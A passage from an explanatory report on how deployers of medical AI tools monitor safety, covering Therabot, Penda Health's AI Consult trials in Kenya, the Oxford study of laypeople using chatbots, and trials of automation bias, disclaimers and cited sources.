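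Several more trials in clinical settings were ending or about to start in July 2026, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Jacobson had earlier mentioned work on substance use disorders. He and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to eventually bring the chatbot into use, so independent trials matter more.

The version of Therabot that the team releases will differ from the one it tested. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Jacobson told Hepburn that the team keeps adopting newer base models. He expects Therabot to behave similarly because the training dialogues stay the same. That is plausible for its therapeutic style but less so for its safety. Hawkins and colleagues found that the same training data can push different base models in opposite directions. Jacobson also said that later trials would rely more on algorithms and less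 on people who read every message. Dartmouth could therefore end up relying on a trial of an older, closely supervised model to support the use of a newer one with less supervision.

Jacobson recognises the problem in *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, his slides for an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration. He opposed bans such as the one in Illinois and asked regulators to approve purpose-built chatbots with human oversight, records of what the chatbots did, monitoring after release and "model-update change control", meaning checks whenever the developer changes the model.

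The developers would not need to repeat the whole trial for every update. They could take conversations from the first trial, have the new model write the next reply at many points, and ask clinicians to compare the old and new replies without knowing which is which. This would catch many faults with little work. It would miss faults that build up over a conversation, because a real user would have responded differently to the new replies. Staff would still need to read live conversations for a while after a major change. A randomised comparison of the old and new versions, like Woebot's, would be justified if the change were as large as a new base model.

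### Reviewing conversations at a larger scale

Reading every message soon becomes impractical as the number of users grows. If 100,000 people wrote as often as the trial's participants, they would send more than 900,000 messages a day. At five seconds each, staff would need about 1,300 hours a day to read them, not counting the chatbot's replies. Olisaeloka and colleagues think this kind of review is unlikely to scale and suggest using software to pick out risky conversations for people to check.

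Spring Health, a US mental health company, tried this in a pilot in late 2025. For two weeks, 125 adults used the chatbot while software scanned every conversation (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*). The company set the software to raise too many alerts rather than too few. Ten people (8%) set off an alert, and a clinician reviewed each alert within two hours. None of the ten needed a phone call. Those flagged for self-harm had mentioned fear of dying in a panic attack or feeling like a burden, but had no suicidal thoughts.

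At the same rate, 100,000 users would set off about 570 alerts a day. If each took ten minutes, clinicians would spend 95 hours a day on them, which would be expensive but possible for a large company. A public service would probably get more alerts per user, and more serious ones, because the pilot excluded anyone who had reported suicidal or self-harm thoughts in the previous two weeks. The pilot shows that clinicians can keep up with a small number of alerts, but it may not have included anyone in real danger, so it does not show that the software catches such people.

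Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested detection more directly. Their tool, ASTRA, uses a version of GPT-5 to check a complete conversation for eight kinds of problem, four in the user's messages and four in the chatbot's replies. Three clinicians invented 100 conversations, some with obvious warning signs and some with subtle ones, and human ratings served as the correct answers.

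| Problem in the conversation | Share that ASTRA detected |
|---|---|
| User shows signs of self-harm | 100% |
| User shows signs of wanting to harm others | 94% |
| Chatbot responds badly to self-harm | 74% |
| Chatbot is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 68% |

ASTRA was better at detecting when a user was in danger than when a chatbot had failed the user. These percentages come from small samples, so even the perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of 84%. Invented conversations are also probably easier to judge than real ones, in which people ramble and make jokes.

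The gap matters because Maxwell's conversation with Tessa, as NPR reported it, contained no sign of a crisis. She asked a question calmly, and Tessa gave dangerous advice in the same tone. An alert system that detects only distress would have missed this, and ASTRA would probably have had to recognise the diet tips as "otherwise inappropriate", the category in which it missed about a third of cases. The 13 replies that Therabot's staff corrected were also errors by the chatbot, so software that screens only users' messages cannot replace the staff who read the replies.

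Most developers do less than either Dartmouth or Spring Health. Of the 21 chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, 12 used fine-tuning as a safety measure, but only a few had people overseeing conversations. Two studies formally monitored harmful events, and none defined what counted as one. HopeBot, which relied on prompts, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care. The reviewers conclude that systems with several layers of protection did better. They are probably right, but so few studies monitored harm that some chatbots with good safety records may have caused harm that went unrecorded.

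A deployer that does not read every conversation can have people read a random sample of those that raised no alarm, as well as the alerts. If one conversation in 100 contains bad advice, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The deployer must tell users that staff may read what they write, and should remove names first. The readers also need to know the condition the chatbot deals with. Maxwell pointed out that Tessa's advice would have sounded harmless to most people, so a reader without experience of eating disorders might well have approved it.

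## Monitoring in use: AI Consult at Penda Health in Kenya

A deployer can find problems by reading a sample of conversations, but still has to change the system and check whether the change helped. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has done this with AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda adapted OpenAI's GPT-4o for the tool with written instructions rather than fine-tuning. The instructions include summaries of clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and patients, and sample alerts. Penda and its research partners have published unusually full accounts of the monitoring, and a clinic with a fine-tuned model could copy most of the monitoring.

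Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Whenever the officer finishes typing in one of five fields, such as diagnosis or medication, the software sends the notes so far to the model. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave her decision unchanged.

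NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect.

### Two reviews of the first version

In the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no harmful advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%).

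Chance does not explain the gap. Penda's team could judge 99 of its 100 cases, and if 7.8% of answers were harmful, a sample of 99 would contain no harmful answers only about three times in 10,000. The two groups probably had different standards. The panel may have been too strict, since one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 cases the panel considered major. A later check found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement, and that in most of them the model had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the notes. Even if the panel was too strict, a count of zero by the deployer's own staff is weak evidence that the tool is safe.

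According to the panel, clinicians fully or partly adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This is worrying, though part of the difference may come from harmful advice that endorsed a clinician's existing mistake, which the clinician could "adopt" by changing nothing.

Some of the model's errors were specific to the setting. It read "FGC", a clinic abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that can be normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. A test written in another country would probably not have revealed either error.

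### The 2025 study

Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically and introduced the new version on 30 January 2025. Korom and colleagues, who came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, studied its use in 15 clinics until 18 April. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. After some departures, 57 clinicians with access handled 20,589 visits, and 49 without it handled 18,990. (These add up to 39,579, although the paper gives the total as 39,849.)

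The software ran in "shadow mode" for the clinicians without access, recording alerts but not showing them. Penda could therefore compare how often the model rated each group's choices as dangerous.

The researchers also gave the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians did not know about AI Consult or the study. They rated the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

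From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). For diagnosis, the paper also gives a number needed to treat (NNT) of 18.1, which means that AI Consult prevented one error in about every 18 visits. Together with the relative risk reduction (RRR), this gives the error rate without the tool:

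$$p_0 = \frac{1}{\text{NNT} \times \text{RRR}} = \frac{1}{18.1 \times 0.160} \approx 0.345$$

The physicians found diagnostic errors in about 345 of every 1,000 visits without AI Consult and about 290 with it. That reduction would be a large benefit if every error mattered to a patient. But many errors remained, so Penda could not rely on the tool to prevent them all.

### How Penda changed the system

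Penda made its first changes to AI Consult before the rollout. It had considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check to when the clinician left a field in the notes. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of unfinished notes, and clinicians got caught in a loop of pop-ups.

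The thresholds for alerts took longer to get right. An alert has to appear often enough to catch dangerous mistakes, but not so often that clinicians stop reading it. Penda continued to show a red alert when vital signs were missing, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. It relaxed the rule on incomplete medical histories, since following every such alert would have required far more detailed notes than its clinicians normally write. Penda made all these adjustments by changing the instructions, including the sample alerts.

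Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check in at least one category was still red. This happened when the clinician had not seen the alert or had not resolved it. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little.

Staff then watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that AI Consult was often too slow because many clinicians were using it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians had also been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Penda also told each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues' rates, and experienced users in each clinic gave weekly feedback. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with access to AI Consult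 and stayed at 40% among the others.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI Consult, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the group without it.

These changes probably explain why the benefit was smaller in the first month, February, when diagnostic errors were only 6.4% lower and treatment errors 4.3% lower. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching in particular, but Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts, so it's unclear from the study how much each change contributed. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, so chance may account for some of the difference.

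During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts about breathing and oxygen. Red alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen, and Penda was not recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody could tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts. A deployer should fix such faults in shadow mode, before anyone depends on the alerts.

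In shadow mode, the software can produce a serious alert that the clinician never sees. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without access to AI Consult, which had produced hidden red alerts for that visit. Showing them would have spoiled the comparison, and nobody yet knew whether the tool helped. But a deployer could have a doctor read the most serious hidden alerts on the same day and call the patient back if necessary.

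### Wrong alerts and missed errors

The left-in-red rate measures agreement with the model, which is useful only if the model is usually right. Korom and colleagues compared the final alert with the physicians' ratings:

| Final alert for that category | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

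The alert colours carry information about diagnosis and treatment, but a third of the treatments marked green contained an error. For the choice of tests, the alerts had no clear relation to the ratings. If Penda rewarded clinicians only for clearing red alerts, they could learn to clear them without improving care.

Clinicians also complained about wrong alerts. One kept getting a red alert for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. In a later trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The alerts were therefore usually worth reading, but clinicians had some reason not to follow them automatically.

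### From better records to better health

OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the 2025 study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. It also publicised the results, in which it has an obvious commercial interest. Random assignment and blind rating make deliberate bias difficult, but they don't solve the problem that the physicians saw only records.

Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes than the other group, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. A fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better justified. The physicians also agreed only modestly with each other on which visits contained errors (a kappa of 0.23 for diagnosis, much closer to chance than to perfect agreement).

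Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the patients treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. Chance could explain this difference, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), reports a randomised trial designed to measure AI Consult's effect on patients' health. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the study. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

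The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% of those without it. Patients were unevenly spread across clinics and clinicians. After adjustment for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

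The trial did not rule out a reduction in treatment failure either. The researchers designed it to detect a drop from 2% to 1%, and their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They also did not add incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached clinicians heavily in the earlier study. Some clinicians in the comparison group may have learned from AI Consult before the trial began.

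The notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had used AI Consult. Better notes do not necessarily lead to much better health within two weeks, because many patients with minor infections recover regardless of what the clinician writes. Preventing 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits would therefore prevent far fewer than 55 treatment failures.

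A study in Nigeria gives a further reason to distrust ratings based on records. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, tested a similar tool at two clinics in Kano. For each of 660 patient visits, a health worker wrote a care plan and then revised it after reading a language model's advice. A physician examined and treated the same patient independently, then compared the two plans without knowing which was which. (The model's advice never affected the patient's treatment.)

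Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The advice led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

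The Kano study compared ratings based on the notes alone with ratings by people who could check the notes against the patient. For the same patients, the second group's ratings were less favorable. This doesn't refute Penda's results, because the tool in Kano was a prototype and its users had less training than Penda's clinical officers. But a deployer that reviews only records should occasionally have a second clinician examine some of the patients too.

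### What to decide before release

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. In their review of the first version, Agweyu and colleagues doubt that deployers will monitor continuously unless a regulator requires it. Penda did much of this monitoring anyway, but made many of the decisions about it during the deployment. A deployer starting now can make those decisions before using the tool with patients.

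The log should contain the notes the model received, its reply, what appeared on the screen, whether the user acknowledged it, and what the user did next, along with the exact versions of the model and the instructions. Logs can reveal software faults as well as bad advice. During the trial, a configuration error briefly gave AI Consult to some clinicians who should not have had it, and staff found and corrected the error.

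A named clinician needs paid time to read a sample of the log, including visits the model marked with a green tick, because red alerts don't show what it missed. In one case in the 2025 study, it did not object to a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. People from outside the organisation should sometimes review the same sample, because Penda's first audit differed so much from the panel's. If a chatbot talks directly to patients, staff need to read its replies too, because no clinician checks them before the patient sees them.

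The deployer must also decide which events will stop the system. In the trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the study. Researchers had to report every death or other serious event to the board within 48 hours. They set no formal rule for stopping if the tool proved clearly effective or ineffective, because clinicians still made the decisions.

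An ordinary deployer could switch the system off at once if its advice appeared to have contributed to a serious injury, and keep it off until someone had investigated. It could also set a limit for less serious errors. If a clinic reviewed 200 red alerts a month and 4.2% were unsafe or inappropriate, as in the trial, it would find about eight in a normal month. If it switched the system off at 15 or more, it would do so in about 2% of months even if the true rate had not changed. If the true rate doubled, it would have about a 70% chance of reaching the limit in the first month. To detect a change faster, the clinic would have to review more alerts or accept more false alarms.

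Users need an easy way to report errors, but few will use it. Penda's clinicians could give each response a thumbs up or thumbs down, and they rated 12.5% of responses. Any staff member could also file a patient safety report. Staff filed only 12 during the 2025 study, although the physicians found diagnostic errors in about a third of the visits they rated. Reports can reveal serious cases quickly, but not how often the system is wrong.

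Patient satisfaction is an even worse measure. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some had probably wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied because they got one.

Finally, the deployer has to decide how to detect changes in the supplier's model. Agweyu and colleagues warn that suppliers often update proprietary models and that a tool's performance can drift. AI Consult uses GPT-4o over the internet, so an update by OpenAI could alter its alerts even if Penda changes nothing. The deployer should ask the supplier for a fixed, dated version and for notice before the supplier withdraws it, but the deployer also needs its own way to check for changes.

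A deployer can check whether the system has changed by storing a few hundred old visits for which clinicians have agreed on the right alert, and running them through the system every week. This is better than tracking only the share of red alerts, which fell at Penda when clinicians improved. The stored notes stay the same, so a clear shift in the alerts must come from the model, the instructions or the software. Replies can vary slightly from run to run, so the deployer should measure the normal variation first. Before adopting a new version, the deployer can run it in shadow mode on current visits and compare its alerts with the old version's before any clinician sees the new ones.

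A clinic that runs a fine-tuned model on its own computers controls when the weights change. It still needs the weekly test because a software update or an edited instruction can also change the model's answers. It must also replace the stored cases when its treatment guidelines change.

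## Whether users act well on the advice: the Oxford experiment

Penda's clinicians can examine a patient before they act on an alert, but someone who asks a chatbot about her own headache has to decide alone what to tell it and what to do with the reply. Even a model that can produce the right answer may not help her, as Bean, Payne and colleagues found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026).

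The researchers, most of them at Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the right level of care from five options, ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice.

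The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

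| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | A little under half | About 43% |

(The figure for conditions in the control group is an estimate. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models.)

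People given a model were worse at naming conditions than people without one, and no better at choosing the level of care. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Choosing the right level of care probably matters more to a patient's safety than naming the condition, because a patient who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor. The models alone chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average, so even perfect communication between user and model would have left many choices wrong.

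### Where the advice got lost

The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points because of what happened in the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's decision.

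The first loss was partly due to users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, but doctors learn to ask about what is missing. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

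The second loss happened when participants chose among the models' suggestions. On average, the models suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If participants had picked at random from the suggestions, about 34% of their picks would have been correct, so their own judgement added very little. One participant relied on the model's tone because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

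Some of the advice was also bad. Two people used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency number.

### Testing the person together with the system

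A clinic that tested any of these models with well-written cases would have concluded, correctly, that the model nearly always recognised the problem. But that result would not have helped the clinic predict what patients would do. The clinic has to test people using the system and count the decisions they make.

Testing a model on exam questions is no substitute for testing it with users. Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the users' scenarios. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a scenario's conditions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer for that scenario.

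Many developers have a second language model play the patient, which is cheap and looks more realistic than an exam. The Oxford team tried this with 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, almost the same as the models alone, so the simulation did not reproduce the drop in accuracy seen with real people. They also named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

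An optimistic simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hard for people. To check this, the researchers fitted a line for each model:

$$\text{human score} = a + b \times \text{simulated score}$$

If $b$ were 1, people would score 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For the level of care, $b$ was between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, it was about zero for two models and slightly negative for the third.

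Simulated patients were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Real people vary in what they notice and how they describe it. Developers still rely on simulation. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a framework for evaluating emergency triage tools for patients, uses GPT-5.2 to play the patient. Simulation can reveal crude faults before any person is involved, such as a tool that tells every simulated heart attack patient to rest, but a good result does not show that real patients will be safe.

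*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the stage that most tests skip, when a patient has a worry and perhaps a bad plan but nobody has yet organized the case. The paper proposes checking whether the model asks the key questions first, corrects an unsafe plan, handles uncertainty about urgency sensibly, and leaves a useful summary for whoever sees the patient next.

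A test with people need not be very expensive. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its chatbot raises the share of people who choose the right level of care from 43% to 53%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ around an average rate $p$, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.48 \times 0.52}{0.10^2} \approx 400$$

people. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, so 800 people would cost £1,800 plus the recruitment platform's fees. The clinic would need scenarios from its own field and participants who resemble its patients in age, language and education. It should also count separately the people who stay at home when they need an ambulance, since an average can hide them.

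### Newer models and real patients

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and all three models are long out of date. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it had phased out the tested model and that newer ones were much less likely to make mistakes in potentially urgent situations. That is very likely true, and it should help users choose the right level of care. But Llama 3, tested without users, already named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped its users identify conditions. They needed a model that asked better questions and stated its conclusion more clearly.

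In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested better questioning by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States to one of five versions of a chatbot that discussed their actual symptoms. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead. The other four had to collect more information, either through the standard questions doctors ask or through questions the model chose. Each version listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the first five included the one the user reported receiving from a health care provider.

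The four questioning versions were 27.6% more accurate on average than the one led by the user. The versions that asked standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, although they might have asked different questions.

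These results are much better than Oxford's, but the study measured something different. The chatbot succeeded if the diagnosis was anywhere in a list of five, whereas the Oxford participants did badly at choosing from a list of about two. Breda and colleagues did not measure whether people then sought the right care. They could check the diagnosis only for the 1,228 people who reported one, so we learn little about those who stayed at home when perhaps they should have sought care.

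Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a more cautious trial at a Boston hospital. One hundred patients discussed their symptoms with AMIE, a Google system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if, for example, the advice might cause harm, but none had to.

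With 100 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. The clinic's staff had already screened out emergencies, and the trial excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or did not speak English as their main language. Every patient then saw a clinician, so the trial shows that AMIE can safely prepare people for an appointment under supervision, but not that they can do without the appointment.

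Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with the leading models of late 2026. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registration of a larger trial, in which 6,360 people used either a language model or an ordinary search engine. The trial ended in July 2025, but no results seem to be available. Until someone publishes such a trial, a deployer shouldn't assume that newer models have solved the problem.

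### Doctors also follow wrong advice

Medical training helps people judge advice, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

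Three reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to use the advice, and only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

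This is over-reliance in a group that should have been well protected against it. The trial shows that a hospital can't assume a doctor will catch an error. It does not show how often over-reliance would cause harm in practice, because few deployed systems are seriously wrong half the time.

Doctors may not improve on good advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, reviews earlier trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In another, physicians with GPT-4 managed cases better than physicians without it, but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI helped physicians whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but physicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. A deployer that pays for a human check therefore has to measure what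 the check adds.

### Warnings, confidence ratings and sources

General disclaimers are the least burdensome measure, since they take none of the user's time, but they have become rare in models' own answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions of the kind patients type into search engines to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

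The decline in disclaimers is real but less dramatic than it looks, because the 2022 figure comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though it can be more useful than a statement about the model's qualifications. Disclaimers were rarest where a mistake could be most dangerous, appearing across all years in 2.5% of answers about medicines and 4.8% of answers about emergencies. A clinic can't assume its base model will include them.

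Sharma and colleagues did not test whether disclaimers change what people do, and there is reason to doubt that they do much. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences between the answers of three chatbots to patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The same sentence under every answer gives a reader no help in telling them apart. (Its legal weight is a separate matter.)

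A rating of each answer gives the reader more information for judging it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), reports a second trial, in which 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The researchers averaged ratings from three models by different developers. The group that saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

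That is the best direct evidence for any of these measures, because the trial randomly assigned the measure itself and scored the physicians' reasoning. It doesn't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced the effect, or whether patients would benefit. The deployer has to run three more models for every answer, which adds cost and probably some delay. The deployer also has to check the ratings, because a green light on a wrong answer could be worse than no light, and AI Consult's green ticks were often wrong.

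Sources can mislead in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed 46 dermatology physicians the answers of CORA, a retrieval system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and were allowed to change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

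When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and every physician saw sources, so the study cannot show how they would have done without them. The wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been more convincing even without the sources. Still, a deployer should not present citations to users as proof of accuracy. The physicians judged that about 40% of the individual sources did not support the answer they accompanied, and a patient would find such mismatches much harder to notice.

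### Questions before advice and a professional check after it

Asking questions first is a direct way to get the facts that were missing from the Oxford conversations, and the SymptomAI trial suggests that it works. It also makes the conversation longer, so some people may abandon it. Only about a third of the 40,000 people who enrolled in that trial completed a conversation, though some may have lost interest for other reasons.

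Sayres, Hao and colleagues found in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) that people generally accept the delay when a chatbot asks them questions. In a trial with 130 users, conversations about the cause of symptoms took about five turns with a chatbot that asked questions and just over three with an ordinary one. Users rated the questioning chatbot as more helpful. They were neutral about which was more efficient and which they would use next time.

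The layout affected whether people answered the chatbot's questions. In an earlier round of interviews, a version of the chatbot placed its questions within or after long answers, and only one person in ten answered them directly. Some thought they were rhetorical. When the researchers put the answer in a separate column, people engaged with the questions again. Sayres and colleagues also cite a study in which simply instructing models to ask clarifying questions made their performance worse.

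Questions do less to prevent the second loss, which occurs when users choose among several suggestions. To reduce it, the chatbot should probably finish with one recommended level of care and the symptoms that would make the problem more urgent, and leave the list of conditions for later. The Oxford transcripts make this approach plausible, but it needs its own test, because a user given a single wrong recommendation has no alternative to consider.

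A required professional check can catch what both the model and the patient miss, but it is the slowest and most expensive measure. In the Boston trial, one physician watched each conversation and another clinician saw the patient afterwards. An ordinary clinic could have a nurse approve each reply before it goes out, which might take minutes during the day, though patients who write at night might wait until morning. The evidence from Pakistan suggests that the nurse should note her own view of the patient's message before reading the model's reply. No trial appears to have tested that routine, but it would at least give the clinic a record of how often she changes her mind, and in which direction.

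### Withheld answers and emergency care

A system can also withhold an answer when it lacks good evidence. Chanda and colleagues' figures give an idea of the cost. Three physicians rated the sources for 192 questions, and at least two of them had to agree that a source supported the answer:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supporting source | 143 | 11 |
| No supporting source | 25 | 13 |

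(The counts come from the published percentages.) If the system had withheld every unsupported answer, users would have avoided 13 of the 24 wrong answers and lost 25 right ones. Losing about two right answers to prevent one wrong one may be worthwhile for a drug dose but not for advice on dry skin. In a larger set of questions, the evidence found met CORA's own, much stricter test for only 45.5%, so a system that answered only those would leave more than half unanswered.

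A deployer needs to test a medical model before leaving the decision to it. *PSEBench* (2026), a test of how models classify reports of patient safety incidents, found that specialised medical models were particularly weak at detecting missing information and at declining to judge when uncertain.

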